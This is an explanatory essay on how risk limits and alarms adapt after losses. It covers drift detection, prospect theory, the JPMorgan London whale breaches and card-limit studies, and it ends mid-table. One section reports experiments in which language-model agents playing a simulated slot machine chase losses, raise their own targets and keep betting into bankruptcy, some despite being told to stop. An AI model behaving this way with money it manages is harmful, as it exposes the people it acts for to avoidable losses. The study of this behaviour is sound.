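A robust estimate of spread, such as the median absolute deviation (MAD), changes little when a few results are extreme. The MAD is the median distance of the results from their own median. For the twenty trading results, it is 1 both before and after the loss of 10. An alarm set three MADs below the median starts at −3 and moves only to −4, so the loss of 7 triggers it. But the loss of 7 would then move the alarm to −7, because even a robust estimate is unsteady with only twenty results.

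Robust estimates also need more data. *Application of Robust Estimators in Shewhart S-Charts* (2018) gives the MAD an efficiency of 37% on normally distributed data, so the MAD needs about 2.7 times as many observations as the standard deviation to be equally precise. Using more observations means a longer window, which makes the limit slower to adapt.

Using the MAD as *s* has a bigger drawback in the position formula, where the loss of 10 leaves the position at 100. The MAD does not rise after the loss, which keeps the alarm sensitive but also stops the position limit from tightening. A firm may therefore need different estimates for the alarm and the position limit.

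Another remedy is to leave flagged results out of the window, which keeps the alarm level at −3 after the loss of 10. This fails when conditions change permanently. If the market becomes five times as volatile and the daily results alternate between +5 and −5, a system that excludes anything more than three standard deviations above or below the mean will exclude every new result. Its estimate of the standard deviation stays at 1 and its position at 100, although an updated estimate would have cut the position to 20. The alarm sounds on every losing day, so it no longer distinguishes a loss of 15 from an ordinary loss of 5.

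*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) proposes a separate test for lasting changes. When the test finds one, the system suspends its alarms, retrains on data from the new conditions and then resumes. This leaves the plant without alarms just after something has changed. If the change was a fault, the retrained system will treat the fault as normal.

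A milder form of exclusion leaves out only the most recent data, so that the system has time to detect a fault before it can affect the baseline. Tveten and Stakkeland (2024), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, used such a lag in detectors for overheating in ship motors. The detectors compare each motor's temperature with a model's prediction and correct for lasting shifts in the difference. Maintenance that changed the cooling had caused such a shift on several ships.

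To test the detectors, Tveten and Stakkeland added 1,000 simulated faults to records from 45 motors. They ran the test once with the real shifts, which had made the motors run cooler, and once with the shifts reversed.

| Normal temperature | Detector | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted up | No correction | 189 | 58 |
| Shifted up | With correction (two versions) | 4 and 10 | 95 each |
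| Shifted down | No correction | 4 | 68 |
| Shifted down | With correction (two versions) | 4 and 9 | 30 each |

Correcting the detector for the upward shift removed nearly all the false alarms but raised the number of missed faults by more than half. This is presumably because a motor that already runs hot is closer to failing, while the corrected detector treats the extra heat as normal. Leaving a limit unchanged can also loosen it. After the downward shift, the uncorrected detector missed more faults than the corrected one because its limit was still based on the old, higher temperatures, so a motor could overheat for longer before its temperature looked unusual.

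The lag protects against faults that are shorter than the lag. Tveten and Stakkeland assume that faults develop within hours while shifts last for more than a day. The worn bearing doesn't fit that assumption, because its fault develops over months.

Freezing the baseline would catch the bearing, but not every slow change. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested simulated robots whose sensor readings gradually drifted from the true values. The detectors compared a model's current prediction errors with its errors before the drift began, so the drift could not affect the baseline. Drift below a certain rate still went largely undetected. Moderate drift made one fragile robot fall before any detector reacted.

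Floors and caps set the range within which a formula may move a limit without fresh approval. If the trading alarm may never go below −5, the loss of 7 triggers it. A second drawdown stop, set 15% below the fund's original peak, would end the series of resets at 85 instead of 72.9. A minimum VaR based on a longer history, like the ten-year floor in the EU's margin rules, would keep some of the crisis in the calculation after it has left the one-year window.

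Someone has to set these bounds narrow enough to have an effect but wide enough to avoid bringing back the false alarms, and a lasting change can make them wrong. A floor under VaR also restricts the desk in years when markets really are calm.

Tveten and Stakkeland found that a fixed alarm at 130 degrees caught every simulated fault, with at most one false alarm in each test. But it typically gave only 15 minutes' warning before the motor failed, compared with 42 minutes or more from the detectors that corrected for shifts. They say that nobody could have set the alarm as low as 130 degrees without detailed knowledge of the motors' history. They suggest using both, with the data-driven detector for early warning and the fixed limit as a backup.

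The remaining remedy is to require a person to decide whether a baseline or a peak resets. In *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024), new data can join the baseline once an operator has labelled them as normal. The operator may know things that the readings don't show, such as whether someone has just replaced a cooling fan. The readings alone may not distinguish a fault from a harmless shift, because both can produce the same alarm, as *Continual learning-based probabilistic slow feature analysis for multimode dynamic process monitoring* (2022) notes.

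Decisions take time, and many of the requests will come from false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), several detectors that look for changes in data raised alerts on multiple days of a test in which nothing had changed. A statistical correction for repeated testing reduced false alarms but made the detectors worse at finding real changes. An operator who has dismissed many false alerts may approve the next reset without looking closely.

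A fund that has to wait for permission to restart may also miss a recovery. Requiring someone to decide whether the old peak still counts adds little protection if that person is the trader who just lost the money.

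## Why people and AI agents may take more risk after losses

A trader who has just lost money may want to take more risk, and if he is close to his limit, he needs somebody to loosen it. He may dislike finishing with a loss so much that he accepts a bad bet to avoid it, or he may take more risk because somebody else would bear most of the next loss. He may also have learned something from the loss about the market or the limit, and only new information like this is a good reason to loosen a limit.

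People and AI agents can take more risk after a loss without anyone loosening their risk limits. A trading desk that uses $6 million of a $10 million value-at-risk (VaR) limit can go up to $9 million without breaching the limit or asking anyone.

### Trying to get back to even

The best-known account of such preferences is prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, extended to cover more kinds of gamble. In this theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the amount they started with. A loss counts for more than an equal gain, and each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. A standard form of the value function is

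*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain of *x*, and

*v*(−*x*) = −2.25 × *x*^0.88 for a loss of *x*.

The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this calculation leaves out.

A person at the reference point is offered an even chance of winning or losing $100. Winning is worth 57.5 to him and losing is worth −129.5, so the bet is worth −36 on average. Declining is worth zero, so he declines. He would accept the bet only if his chance of winning were at least 69%.

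Now suppose he is already $100 down and still measures gains and losses from where he started. If he declines the bet, he keeps his $100 loss, which he values at −129.5. If he takes it, he either returns to zero or loses $200 in total, which he values at −238.3, so the bet's average value is −119.1. That is better than −129.5, so he accepts the bet he would have refused before the loss. He would accept any such bet with a winning chance above about 46%, although at 46% he loses an average of $8.

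The loss weight of 2.25 doesn't affect this second choice, because it multiplies both sides equally. The choice depends on the second $100 of losses hurting only 84% as much as the first. So someone can chase losses without being loss averse, which will matter for language models.

The size of the bet matters too. His favorite even bet is almost exactly $100, just enough to win back the loss. He would refuse an even bet of $300. If he writes off the loss and measures gains and losses from what he has now, he goes back to refusing the $100 bet.

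In experiments with real money, Thaler and Johnson found that people who had lost money were especially attracted to options that offered a chance to break even (*Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, 1990). In most other cases, a loss made people less willing to take risks, according to *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*. The value function doesn't predict that caution, because it implies that the person who is $100 down would also accept an even bet of $20, though only just. Real loss chasing therefore seems to be narrower than the formula implies and to depend on whether the next bet could undo the loss.

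Thaler and Johnson also found that people took more risk after a gain, which they called the house money effect. Anyone looking for loss chasing therefore has to compare behaviour after losses with behaviour after gains. A gambler who raises his stakes after both may be doing so regardless of the outcome.

### When somebody else bears the next loss

A person with no particular feelings about losses may still gamble after one. For example, if a firm with assets of 95 and debts of 100 closed today, its creditors would get 95 and its owners nothing. Limited liability means the owners wouldn't have to make up the missing 5.

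The firm can take a gamble that leaves it with assets of either 110 or 70, with equal probability.

| | Without the gamble | Assets rise to 110 | Assets fall to 70 | Average with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 95 | 110 | 70 | 90 |
| Creditors receive | 95 | 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

On average, the gamble loses 5 in total, but the owners gain 5 because the creditors lose 10. A calm adviser working only for the owners would recommend it.

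The earlier loss created this incentive. With assets of 130, the firm would have ended up with 145 or 105 after the same gamble, enough to pay the creditors either way. The owners' average payoff would have fallen from 30 to 25, so they would have turned the gamble down.

Traders can be in the same position as the owners. If a trader gets a bonus for finishing the year in profit and loses his job for finishing it with a loss, he may not care much whether the loss is $5 million or $50 million, though his employer cares a great deal.

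### When the loss is news

A loss also carries information, which is usually a reason to take less risk. Suppose a risk manager thinks a VaR model is equally likely to be sound, with losses exceeding VaR on 5% of days, or too optimistic, with losses exceeding VaR on 15% of days. After one loss that exceeds VaR, the probability that the model is too optimistic rises from 50% to 75%, so the manager has reason to tighten risk limits.

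A loss can sometimes be a good reason to take more risk. Suppose a trader buys a bond at 90 because he thinks it is worth 100. If a forced seller then pushes the price down to 80, the trader's expected profit doubles, and a limit that makes him sell does harm. But the price may have fallen because other people know that the bond is worth only 75. The two cases can look identical at the time, and the trader has a strong motive to believe the first because he bought at 90.

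### How to tell the explanations apart

All three explanations predict more risk after at least some losses, so the increase alone doesn't identify the cause. Any of them could explain why JPMorgan's traders added to a losing position in early 2012. The explanations differ in what would stop the behaviour.

| Explanation | What should stop it | A colleague with the same data but no loss |
|---|---|---|
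| Preference | Settling the loss, so that the trader measures from a new starting point | Would refuse the trade |
| Incentive | Making the trader bear the next loss | Would refuse the trade, unless his own pay rewards it |
| Information | Evidence that the trade is bad | Would make the trade |

The size of the bet also helps distinguish these explanations. Someone who wants to break even should prefer a bet just large enough to do it. The owners of the insolvent firm have no such stopping point, because an even gamble between 130 and 50 would bring them 15 on average instead of 5. Finally, if the trader has learned something real, the extra risk should tend to be profitable.

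### Traders in Chicago

*Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (Coval and Shumway, 2005) used the last of these tests on proprietary traders at the Chicago Board of Trade. It compared each trader's morning result with the risk he took that afternoon. Traders with morning losses were about 16% more likely to take above-average risk in the afternoon than traders with morning gains. The difference is moderate, since if 50 in 100 traders with morning gains took above-average risk, about 58 in 100 traders with morning losses would.

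A house money effect would have worked against the result, because the comparison group consists of traders who had gained. Coval and Shumway also found that the losing traders bought above the prices that had just prevailed and sold below them. Most of the price change reversed over the next ten minutes. If these traders had learned something about the value of the contracts from their morning losses, the new prices should have lasted.

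According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2005), prices set by traders with morning losses also reversed faster than prices set by traders with morning gains. Other traders apparently recognised these trades as uninformed and traded aggressively against them. The results on price volatility were inconclusive, according to the summary, because the data covered too short a period.

The reversals are good evidence that information is not the main explanation. They are weaker evidence on whether preference or incentive explains the risk-taking, since a trader who gambles because someone else will cover the losses would also accept poor prices.

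### Realised and paper losses

Experiments had long given conflicting results on whether people take more or less risk after a loss. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, reconciled them by distinguishing paper losses, which have yet to be settled, from realised losses. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, write that a loss in his experiments was realised when money was transferred between accounts. People took more risk after a paper loss and less after a realised one.

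Imas favours the explanation that settling a loss closes a mental account and resets the reference point. Under the value function above, a person who is $100 down needs a 46% chance of winning to accept an even-money bet while the account is open, and a 69% chance once it is closed. Because he has the same money and information in both cases, the result is better evidence for preference than a comparison of winners with losers, who differ in both.

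It may also explain why the Chicago traders chased their losses. If they thought of each day as one account, a morning loss was still a paper loss in the afternoon.

Later work supports the effect, with limits. *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking* (2021), a study of slot-machine records from a casino, treats losses as paper losses during a visit and as realised once the gambler leaves. Walsh and Barkett count it among the evidence for Imas's result outside the laboratory. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2021) extended the effect to gains, but found it only for positively skewed gambles, which offer a small chance of a large win.

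Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, tested the opposite kind of gamble, with a small chance of a large loss. Participants took less risk after a loss and more after a gain, and whether the outcome was realised made little difference. This fits the break-even effect, because a single win in such a gamble is too small to recover a large loss.

A trading desk can hold positively skewed positions, such as bought options that will probably expire worthless, or negatively skewed ones, such as sold options that bring small, frequent gains and an occasional very large loss. On this evidence, a loss on bought options is more likely to lead to chasing if the desk can put off settling it. A drawdown stop that closes the positions might therefore also reduce chasing, because it makes the trader accept the loss. This is a guess, though, because the experiments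 didn't study traders asking for higher limits.

### Language models at a slot machine

Developers now use large language models, which learn from text that people wrote, as agents that place trades. A model has no savings to lose, so it is unclear whether any of the three explanations applies to it.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine, starting each game with $100. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so a dollar bet returned 90 cents on average and the best policy was to stop immediately. Every bet was $10 in one version of the game, while in the other the model chose a stake between $5 and $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each version, spread over 32 prompts.

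| Model | Bankrupt with a fixed $10 stake | Bankrupt when choosing the stake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Lee and colleagues measured loss chasing separately from bankruptcy, which is hard to reach with a $10 stake in any case. They used the share of its remaining balance that a model staked. When models chose their stakes, this share rose by an average of 58% after a single loss and 28% after a single win. With fixed stakes, it rose by 10% after a loss, only because the balance had shrunk.

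The 58% needs careful interpretation because the calculation counts any fall in the share as zero, so even a model that varied its stakes at random would show a rise. The mechanical effect also grows with the stake. If a player with $100 bets $30, loses, and bets $30 again, the share of the balance at stake rises from 30% to 43%, a relative increase of 43%, although the bet hasn't changed. The 10% from fixed betting is therefore too low a baseline for models that made larger bets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the mechanical effect and interpret their measure as exposure to risk after a loss, which is a weaker claim than saying that the models raised their bets.

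Their follow-up with LLaMA-3.1-8B says more about what happens after a loss. They gave the model a little more freedom in each version.

| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Bet again after the first loss | Average stake | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 | 2% | 18% | $67.8 | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | $36.6 | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.9 | 15.9 |
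| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.1 | 15.1 |

Raising the maximum stake made no real difference. The model's average stake was the smallest in the table, but it went bankrupt because it kept playing after losses. A trader can fail in the same way by continuing to trade after losses, even if no single trade is very large.

Besides whether the player can choose a new stake, the versions of the game also differ in how much of the remaining money the next bet puts at risk. After losing $70, a player with a fixed stake has only $30 left, and the next bet would take all of it. A player who can choose the stake could continue by betting $5. This may explain some of the difference in results.

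Lee and colleagues also tested three of the other models with the same maximum stake in both versions. The models always bet the maximum in the fixed-stake version. At every maximum, they went bankrupt more often on average when they chose their stakes, by 7 to 45 percentage points. With a maximum of $70, Gemini-2.5-Flash played all 50 games in both versions. It went bankrupt in 20% of games with fixed stakes, which averaged $64.50, and in 62% with chosen stakes, which averaged $47.90.

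### How much comes from the prompt

The prompts in that last comparison added five things to a basic description of the game: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint of a hidden pattern, the payout, and the winning probability. With the basic description alone, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt at any maximum stake. With all five additions and a free choice of stake up to $70, they went bankrupt in 40% and 56% of games respectively, an increase that a fixed trait of the models can't explain.

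Missing information doesn't explain much either. Some prompts gave both the payout and the winning probability, from which a model could work out that it would lose 10 cents per dollar bet on average. In the four models Lee and colleagues checked, these prompts had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower than other prompts with the same number of additions. Prompts with four additions, including both figures, still had a 42% bankruptcy rate. Each spin was also independent, so a model could learn nothing about the next spin from a loss.

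In a second experiment, the models could leave or take one of three gambles each round, all of which lost 10% of the stake on average. Asking a model to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to about 36%, while asking it to maximise its reward made no difference. Models with a target also more often chose the gamble with the longest odds, which had a 10% chance of paying nine times the stake.

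Lee and colleagues treat this as a failure of self-control, but a target changes which bets are best. In a game that loses money on average, a few large bets at long odds generally give the best chance of reaching a distant target, because each additional bet adds to the expected loss. A model that pursues only the target set in its prompt has much the same incentive as the owners of the insolvent firm, who gain nothing from outcomes below 100.

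That can't be the full explanation, because the models also changed their targets. They raised their targets during play in 25% to 37% of games with the target instruction, counting only targets they stated outright. Some models also wrote about recovering losses. In one game, Claude-3.5-Haiku wrote that "even occasional wins can quickly recover losses".

Lee and colleagues told five models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. In games where the model chose its stake, up to $70, the share ending in bankruptcy fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 15% to zero for Gemma-2-9B, and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The two GPT models had no bankruptcies with or without the instruction.

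LLaMA's 47% is the best evidence here of a tendency that persists despite a good prompt, but it comes from a small model. The models' internal activity also provides some evidence of a disposition. In LLaMA and Gemma, Lee and colleagues found a pattern of activity that distinguished each model's bold bets from its cautious ones. Adding this pattern while the model was deciding made it bet more, and removing it reduced the share of the balance staked by about 5 percentage points in LLaMA and 4 in Gemma. But the pattern relates to bold betting in general, so it doesn't show that the models react specially to losses.

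### Other models and deployed agents

Lee and colleagues did not test frontier-scale models and left them to future work. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the slot-machine experiment on the largest current models. The closest studies are on related questions, and their findings are inconsistent.

Walsh and Barkett tested the realisation effect in language models. They described gains and losses to the models, some as still open (paper) and some as settled (realised), and asked how much they would wager next, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Across more than 54,000 responses, larger realised losses led to higher wagers than small ones did, whereas people become more cautious after realising a loss. Large paper losses also raised the wager, but small ones lowered it. The models' wagers depended on how the prompt described the loss, but the pattern didn't match the human one.

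The study also examined the internal activity of one small model, Gemma 3 4B. This activity differed between open and settled losses, but pushing it in either direction left the typical wager unchanged. So a model can represent whether a loss is settled without that affecting its bets.

Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The "poor" player played an average of 37.4 rounds out of a possible 50, and the "rich" one played 1.1. Dubedy interprets this as evidence of prospect theory. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 followed the prompt, which asked the poor player to "take calculated risks" and the rich one to "avoid unnecessary risk". The players also began with different amounts of money, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of earlier losses. The model's rating of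 the risk hardly changed over the poor player's sessions.

Two further studies used single choices, with no history of losses. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o when the choices involved losses, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4. GPT-4.1 also gambled the most when the choices involved only gains, so this isn't good evidence of a growing taste for gambling to avoid losses. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), versions of the reasoning model Qwen3 weighed gains and losses about equally when the prompt was neutral. That rules out strong loss aversion in those models but not loss chasing. Someone who is $100 down and bets another $100 will either break even or lose more, so giving losses extra weight makes betting and stopping look worse in the same proportion and doesn't change the choice.

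In the simulated markets of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI agents tended to sell assets that had gained and keep those that had lost, as human investors do. This held after the analysis controlled for the agents' price expectations, which suggests that information does not fully explain it. However, keeping a losing position is a milder response than adding to it. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) compared 16 simulated traders with strong loss aversion to 16 with weak loss aversion. The strongly loss-averse agents were more likely to stick to their trading style after losses, though the effect was weaker for DeepSeek than for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Qwen. If a developer can adjust the tendency in this way, it depends at least as much on the set-up as on the model.

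The experiments suggest that the prompt and the freedom to keep betting affect how language models bet, with large differences between models. They don't support a stable tendency of language models in general to chase losses. Prompts are still a concern for trading agents, because a developer could easily tell an agent to reach a profit target, and such instructions were among the most damaging. Developers also can't assume that a model that behaved well under one prompt will do so under another.

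*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two fleets of deployed agents over six months and attributes their behaviour more to the software and settings around the models than to the models' reasoning. For example, a slider fixed the agents' leverage while market volatility varied by a factor of 5.7. The risk of a position could therefore change greatly after a loss, or at any other time, without any decision by the model.

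Only one of the deployment studies directly tested whether risk changed after losses. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,627 trades by four agents between February and August 2026. About 18% of the trades involved real orders, and the rest were simulated against live prices. The risk the agents declared for each trade remained stable after losses, even though they could look up their past trades and results.

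Naja and colleagues work for the company that built the agents, so independent confirmation would be welcome. The agents also had little room to take more risk after a loss, because the prompt set the strategy and the risk rules, each agent could hold at most five positions, and separate software carried out the trades. The results therefore provide some evidence that agents can keep their risk steady after losses under such controls, but the same models might behave differently if they could set their own limits.

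## What banks did when limits were breached

In January 2012 one office of JPMorgan Chase exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit, and two weeks later a new model cut its reported VaR in half. The office went on to lose at least $6.2 billion that year. US Senate investigators collected nearly 90,000 documents about the losses, so the decisions on the office's limits are unusually easy to follow. One case can't show how often banks loosen a limit after a breach. A study of credit-card limits at four banks gives a better idea, but it has no data on what the loosening led to.

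### Who controlled the limits

The Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of the bank's surplus deposits. Its London traders also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies failing to repay their debts. Traders who buy this protection gain when investors grow more worried about those companies, while those who sell it collect premiums and gain when the worry eases.

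According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer had to approve any change to or waiver of the bank-wide value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $125 million. The Chief Investment Office had its own VaR limit of $95 million, and Ina Drew, who headed the office and was the traders' boss, had to approve any change to it.

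The rules required an office that exceeded a limit to start reducing its risk immediately, unless the people responsible for the limit granted a temporary exception. In practice, these were soft limits. Dimon told the investigators that a breach was supposed to prompt a discussion rather than an automatic sale.

The office's risk staff were poorly placed to hold that conversation. The office's first official chief risk officer started that January. Drew had originally hired him as a portfolio manager, and he had never worked in risk management at the bank. He reported both to Drew and to the bank's chief risk officer. Peter Weiland, the senior market-risk officer under him, told the investigators that enforcing the limits was not his job.

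### From the breach to the new model

In early January the traders were buying protection, which raised the office's VaR. On 9 January it was $88 million, and the whole bank's was $123 million. On 12 January, before any VaR breach, the manager who oversaw the portfolio told Weiland that a new model would put the office's VaR at about $70 million and that he hoped it would be approved soon. Neither Weiland nor Drew told the traders to stop buying.

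On 16 January the office's VaR passed $95 million and pushed the bank's VaR past $125 million, where it stayed for four days. On 20 January the office's chief risk officer wrote to his counterpart at the bank that the traders were taking offsetting positions every day, but that the more important remedy was the new model, which he expected to cut the office's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. The subcommittee found no significant action to reduce VaR apart from the change of model.

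On 23 January the bank's risk-reporting staff asked Dimon and the chief risk officer to raise the bank-wide limit to $140 million until 31 January. The staff mentioned the new model and the 44% in their email. Both men replied "I approve." Dimon later said that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk staff. Drew approved a temporary increase in the office's own limit to $105 million.

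The bank-wide increase was sensibly temporary, and the limit would return to $125 million at the end of the month, or sooner if the new model came into use. But by 27 January the office had passed its temporary limit of $105 million as well. On 30 January the bank's model reviewers approved the new model, and the bank applied it to the figures for 27 January, which reduced the result from $132 million under the old model to $66 million.

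The breach ended without the office having to shrink its portfolio. Reversing the temporary increases no longer constrained the traders, because they had more room under a $95 million limit with the new model than under a $105 million limit with the old one.

The portfolio also lost money on each of the last nine days of January, more than $75 million in total. The traders responded by selling large amounts of protection, partly to collect premiums that would offset the losses.

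### Why the limit stayed at $95 million

When a new model halves the reported figure, an unchanged limit permits about twice the risk. Going by the figures for 27 January, a desk at $95 million under the new model would have been at $190 million under the old one. The bank told the subcommittee that someone had recommended lowering the office's limit to $70 million along with the change of model, but nobody did.

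Drew explained that "everything can't happen at once". The bank added that the office was already reconsidering all its limits and was due to review this one in March. In late March the office's risk committee discussed a new set of limits and planned several more weeks of review.

Even a $70 million limit would have been looser than the original. It corresponds to $140 million under the old model, and a limit as tight as the original would have been $47.5 million. The gap between the models also changed over time. The subcommittee puts it at 30% to 50%, but the bank's figures for 6 April show $68 million under the new model and $192 million under the old one, a gap of 65%. No single number could therefore have reproduced the old limit exactly. The bank could have kept applying the old limit to the old model until it set one for the new model. It normally ran a new model beside the old one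 for several months, but it did not do so here.

Drew and her colleagues knew the portfolio through the old model's figures and had accepted the $95 million limit on that basis. Keeping the same limit under the new model allowed twice as much risk. One could object that the limit didn't need to be lowered if $95 million was the most the bank was willing to lose on a bad day, because the old model exaggerated the risk and so had restricted traders more than the bank intended. The bank was free to decide that it wanted twice as much risk, but nobody seems to have made that decision.

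### Was the old model too cautious?

JPMorgan denied that it had changed the model to give the traders more room. Work on the replacement had begun months before the breach, partly to meet new international capital rules, and the bank said the old model overstated the risk. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who built the new model, pointed out that the bank's losses had not exceeded its 95% VaR on any day in the previous year. If the model were sound and the days independent, the chance of that over 250 days would be about three in a million.

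The record Hagan cited is good evidence that the bank's VaR was too high for that year's markets. It is much weaker evidence about the office's model, because it covered the bank as a whole and couldn't show how a fast-growing portfolio would behave.

There is evidence that the office wanted lower figures as well as more accurate ones. In December 2011 the manager who oversaw the portfolio sent Drew a plan to cut the office's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion. Model changes would account for $7 billion of the cut and smaller positions for $2 billion. The same manager supervised Hagan, who had never designed a VaR model before and said he felt rushed.

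The new model had serious faults. Hagan typed data into spreadsheets by hand, often for hours a day. The bank's own inquiry later found a component that nobody had approved and a calculation error that probably halved the volatility in the model, which lowered VaR. Investigators told Hagan that his model had cut the VaR figure by 50%. The model reviewers had noticed some of the operational problems before approving the model and asked for repairs, but the office never completed them. The inquiry found some evidence that pressure from the office had hurried the reviewers. On 10 May the bank withdrew the model and went back to the old one.

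Even if the bank was right that the old model overstated risk, it may have been wrong to adopt the new one, which could understate it. The haste is harder to defend. If the office had been within its limit, a few more months of testing would have caused little difficulty. But it was in breach, so waiting meant reducing its positions or asking for another increase, which made this the wrong time to let it press for a quick approval.

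The subcommittee goes too far in treating the bank's third model, adopted later in 2012, as part of a pattern. That model lowered the bank's overall VaR by about 20%, but a sound replacement would also have lowered the figure if the old model really was too cautious.

### The limit that nobody raised or enforced

The office also had a limit on its exposure to credit spreads. A credit spread is roughly the yearly price of protection on a debt, as a percentage of the amount covered. The office was supposed to lose no more than $5 million on the positions it valued at market prices if spreads widened by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). It passed that limit on 6 January. The potential loss per basis point was $18.7 million by 9 February and about $59 million by 17 April, which was 1,074% above the limit.

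From February the office's risk staff suggested temporarily raising the limit to $20 million, $25 million or $30 million. On 1 March the bank's risk group asked the two people responsible for the limit to approve an increase. They were Weiland and the head of the London office, whose traders had caused the breach. Weiland agreed with the idea, but neither of them formally approved or refused it. The traders kept adding positions into late March, and the limit stayed at $5 million until the bank replaced it in May.

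The bank had dropped the required response to breaches of this limit, which loosens a limit just as effectively as raising it. Counting only approved increases would miss this change and make the bank seem stricter about this limit than about VaR.

Weiland thought, with some reason, that the measure was misleading. Suppose an office has sold protection on safe companies and loses $5 million for each basis point their spreads widen. It has also bought protection on risky companies and gains $1 million for each basis point their spreads widen. The measure is calculated as if all spreads move by the same amount, so it shows a net loss of $4 million per basis point. If risky companies' spreads move five basis points whenever safe companies' spreads move one, the gain and the loss cancel out.

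The office could have corrected for this without dropping the limit. JPMorgan's investment bank already used a version of the measure that allowed for such differences. The subcommittee concluded that the more detailed limits the office adopted in May would also have been breached if they had applied earlier. When Drew heard of the breach in February, she called the limit "old and outdated". The office had not reviewed its limits between 2009 and 2011, although bank policy required a review at least once a year.

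The office did not respond to every breach in the same way.

| Limit | First passed in 2012 | Change to the limit or the model | What the traders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office VaR, $95 million | 16 January | Temporary increase, then a new model | Kept adding positions |
| Loss if spreads widen by one basis point, $5 million | 6 January | Increases suggested but never approved | Kept adding positions |
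| Loss if spreads widen by 10% | 22 March | None while trading continued | Stopped trading on Drew's orders the next day, but kept existing positions |
| Loss over five days, $70 million | 26 March | None while the breach was new | Had already stopped trading |

Drew considered the 10% measure especially important, which may be why she acted on it within a day. But by then the portfolio had lost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the losses may have influenced her as much as the breach did.

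Unlike the others, the five-day limit applied to actual losses. When a single day's loss exceeded the one-day limit, also $70 million, staff left that day out of the five-day total to avoid penalising the office twice. If the office lost $80 million on Monday and $10 million on each of the next four days, its losses would total $120 million, but the five-day figure would be only $40 million.

Another measure, based on positions from 22 February, estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year in a worst case, which was close to the eventual loss. Weiland wrote to the manager who oversaw the portfolio that the numbers looked "like garbage", and later explained that he had meant they were unreliable. The head of the bank's model group attributed the latest rise in the estimate to $33 billion of new positions, but the office disputed his method. The measure was not a limit,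 so no rule required anyone to act on the estimate.

### How much the model change explains

When the loss became public in May 2012, experts disagreed about whether VaR had contributed to it, according to *JP Morgan’s ‘London whale’ losses spark VAR debate*.

There is fairly strong evidence that the new model mattered. The net amount of debt covered by the portfolio rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. The trader in charge wrote in March that the need to reduce VaR had earlier kept him from taking as large a position as he wanted. Dimon testified that the new model had allowed the office to take more risk and had contributed to the outcome. Under the old model, the office would have exceeded its $95 million limit from mid-January until May.

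It is less certain whether a continuing breach would have stopped the traders. The OCC, the bank's main supervisor, told the subcommittee that the traders would have had to cut their risk. But the bank let the credit-spread breach run for more than three months, and Dimon and Drew had already raised the VaR limits once. However, the bank reported bank-wide VaR breaches to its most senior managers, while credit-spread breaches went to less senior staff. The VaR limit was therefore probably harder to ignore, and the office's hurry to escape it suggests that the traders thought so too.

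The loss had causes besides the model. The subcommittee counts the bank's failure to lower the limit as a separate failure. The office also lacked concentration limits, which cap the size of a position in any one instrument. JPMorgan's investment bank had them, and the bank's chief risk officer said that similar limits would have prevented the office from building up such large positions. The size of the loss doesn't by itself prove that the new model was wrong, because VaR estimates the loss on an ordinary bad day and the $6.2 billion built up over months.

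### Card limits at four banks

Eder and colleagues studied everyday breaches in card portfolios, most of them far smaller. The median breach was 16% above the limit. They analysed 79 measures related to card balances and estimated how a breach in one month affected the chance that the bank would change the limit in the next, controlling for differences between banks and between months.

The estimated chance that a limit would change the following month was about 5.4% after a month without a breach. A breach raised that chance by 6.9 percentage points, to about 12%, so the limit still usually stayed the same. From April 2020 the increase was larger, at 10.4 points.

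Some of these changes tightened limits. To separate tightening from loosening, Eder and colleagues compared limits by how much of each one the bank was using in the previous month. The table shows how much more likely each kind of change was, in percentage points, than when the bank was using less than 70% of the limit.

| Use of the limit in the previous month | Loosening | Tightening |
|---|---|---|
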